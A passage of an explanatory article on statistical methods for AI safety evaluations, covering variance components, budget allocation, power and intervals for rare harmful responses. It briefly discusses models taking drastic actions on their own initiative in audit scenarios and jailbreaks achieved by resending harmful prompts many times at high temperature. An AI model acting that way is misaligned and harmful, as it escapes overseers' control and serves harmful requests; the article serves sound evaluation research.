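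The generator's settings can change rankings too. Gupta and colleagues ranked models by how much they favoured themselves when judging, then varied the evaluating model's reasoning effort. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased in nearly every version of the test. That result is more convincing than a small p-value from any single version because it doesn't depend on one choice of settings.

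Improving a task generator also changes the population of tasks. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious, so some models missed them. The models had not changed, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable.

For this reason, Anthropic calls the mix of situations in Petri largely arbitrary and advises reading its scores only as comparisons between models. The September system card makes a similar point about its own audit and lists gaps in coverage, including very long tasks, groups of agents and languages other than English. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model with the instructions and surrounding software from its real deployment,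 which should make the generated situations more realistic.

Evaluators can test how much the generator matters by having several models write scenarios and reporting the results for each. If the claim extends to scenarios from any competent writer, each generator is a cluster. With only four generators, the 95% interval needs a multiplier of 3.2 instead of 1.96, and it may still be too narrow if all four models were trained on similar text and omit the same situations.

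## How should a budget be divided between reruns, items and task families?

The best split depends on how much variance each source adds to the score and how much it costs to sample more of that source. Evaluators usually know the costs but not the variances, which they can estimate with a small pilot. They can then use simple arithmetic to predict the error bar of any larger design.

### A pilot, then a projection

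This procedure comes from educational testing, where a student's essay mark depends partly on which questions came up and who marked the answers. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance of a score among such sources. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains the theory's two steps. In the *G-study*, the evaluator collects data in which the sources vary and estimates the variance from each. In the *D-study*, the evaluator uses those estimates to calculate the error of untried designs.

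The projection divides each variance by the number of separate draws that the design makes from that source. For an average over N items, K runs per item and J judges (people or models that score the responses):

variance of the score = item variance / N + rerun variance / (N × K) + judge variance / J + item-by-judge variance / (N × J)

Judge variance is the spread in overall leniency between judges. Item-by-judge variance comes from disagreements about particular items. Adding items doesn't reduce the judge variance, because the same lenient judge scores all of them.

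*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, checked whether such projections work for language models. It estimated the variances from the first 10 runs in each of three datasets, then predicted how closely the averages of two larger, separate sets of runs would agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 39 predictions, 37 met its criterion of falling within 0.05 of the observed agreement, and the other two partly met it. This is good evidence for projecting the effect of more runs, but the paper didn't test projections for new items or judges.

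### What a pilot can separate

An evaluator can't estimate the variance from a source if the pilot included only one level of it. If one judge scores everything, that judge's leniency shifts every score equally, so the evaluator can't detect it from the data. The sources also have to be *crossed*, meaning that each level of one occurs with each level of the others. If one judge scores Monday's runs and another scores Tuesday's, a difference could come from either the judge or the day.

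| Pilot layout | Variances an evaluator can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One run per item, one judge | Only the total | How much is item variance and how much is rerun variance |
| Several runs per item in one afternoon, one judge | Item, rerun | Shared run effects, judge leniency |
| The same runs spread over several days | Item, rerun, day | Judge leniency |
| Several judges, each scoring every response once | Judge leniency as well | Whether judges truly disagree about a response or just score inconsistently |
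| Several judges, each scoring every response twice | Disagreement and inconsistency as well | Effects of anything held constant, such as the prompt |

Repeats are informative only if the model generates a new answer each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked judge models to score each response three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service that passed on the requests had stored the first answer and returned it again. Without the identifier that the log recorded for each answer, Anand would have missed this, and the judges would have looked almost perfectly consistent.

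Repeats within one run can also share an error that averaging them does not remove. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) ran the same search procedure, which calls a hosted language model, eight times on 120 tasks with the random seed and starting samples fixed, and results still changed on 23 tasks. Repeats within one run varied by about 0.9 solved tasks, but all repeats in a run also shared an offset with a standard deviation of 1.63. Three repeats in one run therefore have a standard error of 1.71 tasks, while one repeat in each of three runs would have a standard error of about 1.1. Independent changes on the 23 tasks could produce an offset that large, so it need not come from a server problem that affected many tasks at once. A pilot confined to a single run would have missed the offset whatever its cause.

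### Judges and prompts as sources of variance

A fully crossed pilot quickly becomes large, since five prompt wordings, three judges and eight repeats require 120 calls per item. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, ran a design of this size on the safety benchmark AILuminate to find out how much of it was necessary. Four models responded to 36 prompts, giving 141 usable responses. Three judge models labelled each response safe or unsafe under five wordings of the judging instructions. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the disagreements were mostly about whether a refusal was adequate.

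Differences in judge leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Judges' disagreement over particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how they reacted to the wording added 12.4%. The responses themselves contributed 20.8%. Repeated calls and the overall effect of wording each contributed less than 0.5%.

These shares describe the full design, so they can be scaled to smaller designs. The table sets the full design's variance at 100 and omits the small remaining components. Standard errors are relative to the usual design of one wording and one judge.

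| Design | Judge leniency | Wording-by-judge | Response-by-judge | Responses | Total | Standard error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 judge | 131 | 186 | 50 | 21 | 388 | 1.00 | 1× |
| Same, with three times the responses | 131 | 186 | 17 | 7 | 341 | 0.94 | 3× |
| 1 wording, 3 judges | 44 | 62 | 17 | 21 | 143 | 0.61 | 3× |
| 3 wordings, 3 judges | 44 | 21 | 17 | 21 | 102 | 0.51 | 9× |
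| 5 wordings, 3 judges, 8 repeats | 44 | 12 | 17 | 21 | 94 | 0.49 | 120× |

This rough calculation reproduces the published projection, in which three wordings and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. Most of the gain comes from the judges. Three judges with a single wording cut the error by 39% at three times the cost, while spending the same money on more responses would cut it by 6%.

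The percentages are uncertain because three judges give only a rough idea of how much judges vary, although the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn. The calculation also treats the judges as a sample from a wider population. Messing acknowledges that this makes the intervals too wide for a fixed-set claim about judges, where the evaluator only wants to know how these three judges would rate the model.

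The answer is different for other benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and the choice of prompt only 2.7%. But Messing had excluded a fifth prompt, which produced many cut-off responses because it didn't tell models to answer with a letter. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to prompt choice to 70%. The pilot's result therefore depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator considers reasonable versions of the same test.

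#### When two models share a judge

A judge who is equally lenient to both models doesn't affect the gap between them, so the largest variance component in Messing's analysis mostly cancels in a comparison. A judge can still affect the gap by favouring one model over the other, which Messing's analysis doesn't measure.

Anand analyzed 350,000 judgments, in which nine judges rated up to 59 systems (models with particular prompts) from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions, the scores of two systems rated by one judge on 30 items had to differ by 0.63 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With 80 items the threshold fell only to 0.54, and those two figures imply that it would stay above about 0.48 however many items were added. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than the threshold. The nine judges included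 a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, so the threshold would be lower with a panel of current models.

The judging format mattered more than the number of judges. When judges picked the better of two responses instead of rating each one, they almost always agreed on which systems were better. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so an evaluator using this format needs to show each pair in both orders.

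Microsoft researchers seem to have found the opposite of what Messing found. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) collected three sets of responses from each of three models to 120 questions about office documents, and had a panel of three judge models grade each set three times. The standard deviation between sets of responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times that between gradings of one set. They concluded that the budget is better spent on new responses than on regrading.

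These results are compatible because they measure different kinds of judge noise. Shaik and colleagues measured how much the same panel's verdicts changed when it regraded the same responses, while Messing compared different judges. A judge can be equally harsh every time, so regrading with the same panel would not reveal the main problem in the AILuminate data.

### When the data are uneven or sparse

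The formulas so far work best when every item has the same number of runs and every family has plenty of items. Real data are often uneven, especially for agents, where one attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. *Hierarchical models*, also called multilevel or mixed models, can use such data. They estimate all levels together, assuming that the families (or items, or judges) are draws from a common distribution.

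*Partial pooling* moves each family's estimate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the family has less data. Suppose families' true harmful response rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. In one family, a model gives 3 harmful responses to 10 requests. A rate from 10 requests has a sampling error of about 9.5 points, slightly more than the spread between families, so the pooled estimate is about 18% rather than 30%. With 60 harmful responses to 200 requests, it would be about 29%.

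Pulling each family's estimate toward the overall average makes the estimates more accurate on average. It can be the wrong choice for a safety test that looks for unusually dangerous families, because it makes those families look less dangerous. An evaluator should also report the raw counts and test any surprising family with more requests.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends Bayesian versions of these models for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points each. The models work with the log-odds of success, which keeps estimates between 0 and 100%. The analyst also has to specify *priors*, which state how plausible different values were before seeing the data. *HiBayES* recommends checking that results simulated from the priors look reasonable and that separate runs of the fitting algorithm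 agree.

One of their examples combines 1,257 coding questions with 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over questions gives reasoning 84% of the weight, while the hierarchical estimate falls midway between the two subject scores. The midpoint is more sensible if both subjects matter equally, but averaging the two subject scores would also produce it. The model also gives an interval for overall performance, but its width depends heavily on the prior because two subjects provide very little information about how much subjects vary in general.

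Their test for equivalence is harder to defend. They treat two models as performing equally if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model tested on very few items has a wide interval that could contain almost any other, so two models can pass this test just because one of them has too little data.

NIST compared mixed models with simple averages on real and simulated benchmarks. The mixed models gave similar scores, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, if their assumptions held. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data and use the fitted difficulties to find problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the models found the questions. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a related framework that lets evaluators assess judge models while also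 answering their main question.

For a balanced test with hundreds of items, a hierarchical model adds little beyond an average and a clustered standard error. It is most useful when some families have 5 items and others have 200, or when an evaluator needs estimates for many small groups.

### How many runs per item?

Suppose each item costs c_item to write and check, and each run costs c_run. A budget B then pays for N = B / (c_item + K × c_run) items. Substituting this into the variance formula gives

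variance of the score = (item variance + rerun variance / K) × (c_item + K × c_run) / B

When this product is multiplied out, only two terms depend on K. One is item variance × c_run × K, which grows with more runs because they leave less money for items. The other is rerun variance × c_item / K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K* = √( (rerun variance × c_item) / (item variance × c_run) )

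More runs are worthwhile when items are expensive, runs are cheap or results vary a lot between runs. In the LeetCode study, Zhou and colleagues found that rerun variance was 0.28 times item variance, so K* is 0.53 × √(c_item / c_run). Their five runs per problem would be optimal if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. They conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile at a cost ratio of about 3.5, where K* passes 1. But if every item gets the same number of runs, that number must be whole. Going from K to K + 1 runs lowers the variance for the same budget only if K × (K + 1) is less than K* squared, so a second run of every problem is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about 7 times as much as a run.

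A rough estimate of the costs is enough. If problems cost ten times as much as the evaluator assumed, five runs would make the interval only 1.3% wider than under the best possible design. If they cost a tenth as much, it would be 9% wider.

The same rule applies to regrading. In the data from Shaik and colleagues, grading every response twice would be worthwhile only if collecting a response cost at least 5 to 17 times as much as grading it, depending on the model.

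#### Items that already exist

If a benchmark has more items than the evaluator can afford to run, it is best to run as many items as the budget allows, once each, because the additional items are already written. Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents and recommend adding runs only after every item has been used. A small random subset is still worth running twice to estimate the rerun variance.

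Messing simulated this choice on MMLU with a pool of 200 questions. Running each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of a design based on the pilot's projections. After using all 200 questions, that design used the rest of the budget for different prompts, which eventually halved the error compared with running each question once under a single prompt.

#### Paired comparisons

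For a comparison of two models on the same items, the formula for K* uses the item and rerun variances of the gap between their scores, and c_run is the cost of running both models once. Pairing removes much of the item variance, so the best number of runs goes up. The table uses the item and rerun variances from the earlier paired example, which are 0.16 and 0.05 for one model and 0.032 and 0.10 for the gap.

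| Cost of an item, in runs of one model | Best K for one model's score | Best K for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 4 | 9 |

The two models need not have the same number of runs. The best number for each is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its rerun variance to its cost per run. If model A costs nine times as much per run as model B and has the same rerun variance, it should get a third as many runs.

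#### Fixed-set claims

If a claim is only about the items already in the benchmark, the whole budget should go into running those items. Items with less predictable outcomes should get more runs. The error of the average score is smallest when the number of runs for each item is proportional to √(p_i(1 − p_i)), where p_i is the probability that the model passes item i. An item that the model passes half the time therefore needs about 3.6 times as many runs as one it passes 2% of the time.

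*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives a method for dividing repeated judge queries this way when the variances are unknown. The method is designed to keep the largest error on any single item small, so it allocates runs in proportion to the variance itself. It uses a cautiously high estimate of each variance so that a few identical results don't exclude an item from further queries.

This approach can underestimate how often rare behaviour occurs. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of complying with every harmful request. An evaluator runs each request twice, then runs only those with mixed results eight more times. About 81% of requests produce two refusals and are scored 0%. The mixed ones average 18% over all ten runs. The estimated overall rate is about 4% instead of 10%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using the first two runs only to decide how many fresh runs each item gets, then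 calculating the score from fresh runs of every item.

### How small a gap can the test detect?

An evaluator can check in advance whether a budget is large enough to detect a difference of a given size. A test's *power* is its chance of finding a significant difference when there is a real one of that size, and the usual target is 80%. To reach that target, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is the margin that keeps the result above the threshold 80% of the time.

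Miller turns this into a formula for the number of items in a paired comparison:

N = 2.8² × (item part + rerun variance of A / K_A + rerun variance of B / K_B) / gap²

In Miller's first example, the item part of the variance is 1/9, and there is no rerun noise because the evaluator reads the token probabilities directly. Detecting a gap of 3 points then takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many questions.

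The formula can also be solved for the smallest gap that a test of fixed size can detect. In Miller's second example, with 198 questions and a rerun variance of 1/6 for each model, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Both examples contain the error mentioned earlier. With the correct item variance of 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the detectable gap in the second falls from 12.9 points to 6.8 as runs are added. The first example also assumes no rerun noise. With the second example's rerun variances and one run per question, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 3,600 questions.

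Miller recommends estimating the inputs from earlier data with many runs per item. He gives an adjusted formula for clustered items. For the pilot, he advises sampling whole clusters, because single items from different clusters would not show how similar items within a cluster are.

The definition of a detectable difference varies between papers. Anand's thresholds are 1.96 standard errors of the gap, and they would have to be 43% larger to give 80% power.

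### Dividing $12,000

Suppose an evaluator has $12,000 to find out whether model B complies with harmful requests less often than model A. An earlier test of 400 requests in eight scenario families found a 3-point gap, but the confidence interval for the gap across new families included zero. Those requests are now public, so the evaluator uses them only for a pilot.

The existing results give some of the variances. The gaps in the eight families have a variance of 0.0019, and scatter among the 50 requests within each family would produce about 0.0014 of that alone. The variance between families is therefore about 0.0006, or a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Within families, the variance of the gap is about 0.07 per request, but with one run each the evaluator can't tell how much of it is rerun noise. Running all 400 requests again on another day costs $200. Suppose this splits the 0.07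 into an item part of 0.02 and a rerun part of 0.05. The evaluator spends another $100 having a second judge model rescore one full run, which leaves $11,700.

A new family costs $150 to design, a request costs $5 to write and check, and one run of both models costs $0.50, including one judge. The reasoning behind K* extends to any number of levels. At each level, the total number of units should be proportional to √(variance / cost per unit):

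- **Families:** √(0.0006 / 150) = 0.002
- **Requests:** √(0.02 / 5) = 0.063
- **Runs:** √(0.05 / 0.50) = 0.316

Dividing each result by the one above it gives about 32 requests per family and five runs per request. A family then costs $390, so the budget covers 30 families. The table compares this design with others that cost about the same. The last column shows the gap each design would detect 80% of the time, using the larger multipliers needed when there are few families.

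| Families | Requests per family | Runs per request | Standard error of the gap (points) | Detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 5 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 43 | 1 | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 38 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 6 | 5 | 0.97 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 175 | 5 | 0.98 | 3.2 |

The variance between families is the least certain input, because eight families are too few to estimate it precisely. It could be zero or ten times the estimate. If it were 0.003, five times the estimate, the best design would have about 46 families with 14 requests each. A compromise of 38 families with 21 requests each is safer, because its standard error is within about 2% of the smallest possible at both the estimated variance and 0.003.

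The evaluator also has to decide whether to pay for a second judge. If judges typically differ by 1 point in the gap they report between the two models, using a single judge raises the standard error from 0.73 points to 1.24, and adding families doesn't reduce the judge's contribution. The evaluator can't determine the size of this effect from the pilot, because two judges give only one comparison. At 12.5 cents per response, a second judge would cost about $1,000, which the evaluator can cover by dropping three families. The standard error would then be 1.04 points instead of 1.24 if judges differ that much, and 0.76 instead of 0.73 if they don't differ at all. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so the final design has 35 families, 21 requests per family, five runs per request and two judges, with one full run of both models on each of five days.

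## What evidence shows that one model is safer than another?

The final design in the previous section could detect a gap of two or three points between two models' harmful response rates. That gap would show that model B is safer only if the two rates measured the same thing (conceptual coherence) and measured it accurately (measurement validity). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out these conditions in *Comparison requires valid measurement* for the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a model to comply. An error bar doesn't show whether either condition holds. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one might find a highly significant difference, but that difference would not show which drug was better.

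### One attempt or the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published study of attacks on a Llama 2 model, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one. Its researchers drew one response to each request for the established attack. For the new one, they drew 392 responses to each request, using 49 combinations of sampling settings, and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. If a model has a 1% chance of complying with a request on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in 392 attempts is 98%. Much of the 58-point gap could therefore come from the number of attempts.

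Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses from each of two Llama 2 chat models to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

At higher temperatures, p_i, the chance that prompt i produces a harmful response, fell for many prompts but rose from almost zero to slightly above zero for others. The average therefore hardly changed, while the number of prompts that would eventually produce a harmful response grew. Raising the temperature seems to have turned item variance into rerun variance, the reverse of what greedy decoding does. A best-of-many score goes up when rerun variance does.

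Sending the same prompt repeatedly is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and the model complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

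### Two models with the same rate

The split between item variance and rerun variance matters here beyond its effect on the length of the error bar. In a simpler example than the running one, Model A misbehaves with probability 2% on each of 100 prompts, while Model B always misbehaves on two of the prompts and never on the other 98.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response rate | 2% | 2% |
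| Total variance of one response | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Item variance | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Rerun variance | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Standard error for new prompts, one run each (points) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Standard error for new prompts, 50 runs each (points) | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Prompts with a harmful response within 50 attempts | 64% | 2% |

The 64% is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰. The two models do the same amount of harm if every user asks once and gives up, but model A does far more if users keep trying. With model B, anyone who finds one of its two bad prompts can share it, and it will work every time. However, model B's developer can also find and block those prompts, which wouldn't work for model A because its failures follow no pattern.

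The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A third model that always misbehaves on four prompts has twice model A's harmful response rate, but after 50 attempts on each prompt, it has misbehaved at least once on only 4% of prompts, compared with 64% for model A.

An evaluator can tell A and B apart with little extra work. A full run of either model will typically produce about two harmful responses. If the evaluator reruns only those two prompts, model B will misbehave on both again, while model A has only a 4% chance of misbehaving again on at least one.

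Estimating the risk from 50 attempts is harder. An evaluator might run each prompt five times and put the observed rates into the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p_i)⁵⁰. About 90% of model A's prompts would produce no harmful response in five runs, so the formula would give them a risk of zero, and the overall estimate would be about 10% instead of 64%. A claim about 50 attempts needs close to 50 attempts per prompt, or a statistical model of how p_i varies that the evaluator is willing to defend.

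### Rates near zero

The usual interval is least reliable when harmful responses are rare, which is what developers aim for. With no harmful responses in 100 prompts, the formula √(s(1 − s)/N) gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that the model never misbehaves. With two in 100, the 95% interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. With 100 prompts, any nonzero rate below 3.7% gives an interval that extends below zero.

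*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* measured how often CLT-based intervals contained the true rate in simulations where that rate was known. When true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, nominal 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That average includes many rates near one half, where the formula does well. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no cases. The interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so coverage is only about 63%. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow in the simulations, and they fail in the same way here because resampling from 100 zeros always gives 100 zeros.

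The paper recommends either of two replacements. The *Wilson interval* asks which true rates are compatible with the observed one, using the scatter that each candidate rate would produce rather than the scatter in the data. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[ s + z²/2N ± z√( s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N² ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After h harmful responses in N, the plausible rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + h and 1 + N − h, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The two methods almost agree:

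| Harmful responses | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.6% to 7.0% |

The flat starting assumption is debatable because it implies that a leading model is as likely to misbehave half the time as 0.5% of the time, which few people would believe. The assumption has little influence on the estimate with hundreds of items, but with 20 items and no harmful responses, the average estimate is 4.5% and depends heavily on it.

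Both of these methods assume that items are unrelated. In the simulations, only a Bayesian method with a separate rate for each cluster gave correct intervals for small clustered tests. The clustered standard error was too small, as it usually is with few clusters. The paper provides code for this case and for paired comparisons.

#### What zero failures can rule out

When a test finds no harmful responses, an upper limit on the harmful response rate is more useful than an interval. If the true rate is r, the chance of finding none in n independent responses is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so finding none in 300 responses rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence.

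Now suppose the 300 responses came from 60 prompts run five times each. For a claim about those 60 prompts, the limit is still 1%, however unevenly the risk is spread among them, because an uneven spread makes 300 safe responses less likely. For a claim about new prompts, the limit can be as weak as 5%. If the model always or never misbehaves on a given prompt, like model B above, the four extra runs of each prompt add no information, and the evaluator has only 60 observations.

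The evaluator would normally use the intraclass correlation to place the limit between 1% and 5%, but can't estimate it when every result is the same, so the cautious choice is 5%. Running 300 different prompts once each would have given a limit of 1% for both claims. If the prompts come from a few scenario families, the limit for new families is even higher.

Models are also hard to compare when harmful responses are rare. Suppose model A gives three harmful responses on 300 prompts and model B gives none on the same 300 prompts. The exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. If B still gave none, A would have to give at least six for the p-value to fall below 0.05. When both models nearly always behave well, an evaluation can show that both rates of harmful responses are low, but it will seldom show which is lower.

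### Errors that more data will not remove

Chouldechova and colleagues give examples that break two assumptions made so far, that the prompts are harmful and that the judge is right. One widely cited collection has 160 prompts that supposedly violate AI companies' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. But many of the prompts are innocuous, such as one asking how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited complying with one and clearly allowed complying with two, and that the other seven were borderline. If one model answers more of the innocuous prompts than another, it gets a worse safety score even though those answers make it more useful.

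The judge's mistakes matter in a comparison when they differ between models. Let t be the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels harmful. If the true harmful response rate is r, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful responses 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These numbers imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. The 14-point gap is a bias, so more prompts or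 more runs would narrow the error bars without removing it.

When harmful responses are rare, safe responses that the judge wrongly flags can outnumber the harmful ones it catches. Suppose both models have a true rate of 1% and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from each. If it wrongly flags 1% of model A's safe responses and 3% of model B's, the measured rates are 1.9% and 3.9%. Model B then looks about twice as dangerous, though the true rates are equal. The judge perhaps flags more of model B's safe responses because its refusals include longer explanations that mention the harmful topic.

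A judge can make more errors on one system than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for text diffusion models, which are language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Under one type of attack, an existing defence cut the harmful response rate of Dream 7B from 82.0% to 33.3% according to one judge. According to another judge, given the same full responses, the rate rose from 80.7% to 84.0%.

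The standard deviations between seeds were 1.0 to 2.5 points, so this disagreement isn't rerun noise. The defended model's text had also become about 50 times less predictable to another language model, which suggests it was badly garbled. One judge may have scored whether the response fulfilled the request, and the other whether it contained unsafe content.

An evaluator who knows t (the share of harmful responses the judge flags) and f (the share of safe responses it flags) for each model can recover the true rate as (measured rate − f) / (t − f). Estimating t and f requires experts to label some responses from both models by hand, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the results separately for each model. These estimates add uncertainty to the corrected rates. If f is about 2%, experts who check 400 safe responses per model can estimate the difference in f only to within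 about 1.9 points, which is hardly precise enough to validate a gap of 2 or 3 points. Having experts read every flagged response is more efficient, because these include all the wrongly flagged ones and there are few to read when harm is rare. Experts can then label a random sample of the unflagged responses to estimate how much harm the judge missed.

### How much worse is "no less safe"?

Developers often want to show that a new model is at least as safe as the old one. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and "similar to that of Opus 4.8". Its system card describes the model's vulnerability to malicious attacks when it works as an agent as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models. Readers can check such claims only if they know how large a difference still counts as similar.

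A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models are similar, since a test of 20 prompts would rarely produce a significant difference between any two models. Medical researchers deal with this by choosing in advance the largest deterioration they would accept, called the *non-inferiority margin*. The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

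Suppose an old and a new version of a model each comply with 28 of 400 harmful requests. They disagree on 20 requests, ten in each direction. The estimated gap is zero, with a standard error of √20 / 400, or 1.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 2.2 points. The evaluator can call the new version no less safe if the margin, the largest rise they will accept, is 3 points. They can't if it is 1 point, because the data are compatible with a rise from 7% to 9.2%, almost a third more harmful responses. If the versions really are equally safe and disagree at this rate, the evaluator would need about 3,900 requests for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin.

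A margin of 1 percentage point is modest if the old model's rate is 7%, but it would let a rate of 0.5% triple. Small deteriorations can also accumulate across releases. If each release only has to be within 1 point of the one before, five releases could add 5 points to the rate without any of them failing the test. Comparing every release with the same reference model avoids this, as long as that model is still available to run.

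### Many behaviours, many false alarms

Safety assessments test many behaviours, and each test can show a difference by chance. Suppose we compare two equally safe models on 20 unrelated behaviours, testing each at the usual 5% significance level. On average, one test will show a significant difference, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 behaviours, each needs a p-value below 0.0025, and the multiplier for confidence intervals rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. A test that had an 80% chance of finding a given difference would now have a 41% chance.

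That trade may be a bad one in a safety test, because a missed regression reaches users, while a false alarm only leads to another round of testing. It seems better to treat every difference that is significant before correction as provisional and retest it on fresh prompts. A false alarm has only about a 1 in 40 chance of being significant in the same direction again. The Anthropic system card for Mythos 5 reports some regressions in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the instructions that its app gives the model, and said it was working on a fix in training. With so many areas tested, a few regressions could be due to chance, but the effort of acting on them was small compared with the possible harm.

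Whether the correction is needed also depends on what the developer wants to claim. The developer needs it to claim that model B is safer on at least one of the 20 behaviours, but not to claim that it is safer on all 20, because then every test has to succeed. The second claim is very hard to establish, though. If model B really is safer on all 20 and each test independently has an 80% chance of showing it, the chance that all 20 tests do is about 1%.

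Publishing only the best score among several versions of a model can also inflate the result, and readers can't see the selection. Messing cites a finding that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before its launch and only the best score was published. The best of 27 equally good variants will on average score about two standard errors above its true level. On a safety test with a standard error of 1.5 points, that would make the winner look about 3 points safer than it is. Running the chosen variant on new prompts removes this bias. Yusuf and colleagues took this precaution by choosing settings on a development set separate from their evaluation prompts.

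### What published intervals cover

Safety papers often report only the spread across random seeds. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) strengthened the parts of six open models that seemed to produce refusals, then tested the original and edited models on 100 adversarial prompts with five seeds. For Llama 3 8B, the share of safe responses rose from 80.2% to 99.4%, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 0.8 points across seeds. They concluded that the improvement was "genuine and repeatable".

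Those standard deviations measure only rerun noise. The conclusion here still holds if the 100 prompts are treated as a sample of similar ones. The standard error of the 19-point gain is then at most about 4 points, and the other five models gained 40 points or more.

Changing the attack made much more difference than changing the seed. When Chu and colleagues optimised the attack afresh against each edited model, the average gain across the six models was about 28 points, compared with 43 in the five-seed test. For Guanaco 7B, the gain fell from 41 points to 8, with the safe share rising from 10% to 18%. A gain of 8 points on 100 prompts could easily be chance. The five-seed test supports a claim about attackers who reuse an attack that worked on the old model, and its interval does not cover attackers who adapt, as in the second test.

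Yusuf and colleagues report both kinds of uncertainty, so the two can be compared. They ran 600 prompts with three seeds each. Their main results give the standard deviation across seeds, and an appendix gives 95% intervals from a bootstrap that redraws prompts and keeps each prompt's three responses together. The table shows the harmful response rate of one model, LLaDA 8B, on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Its standard errors are calculated from the published figures.

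| Version | Harmful response rate | Standard error from seeds (points) | Standard error from prompts (points) | 95% interval from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.6% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 35.7% to 41.5% |
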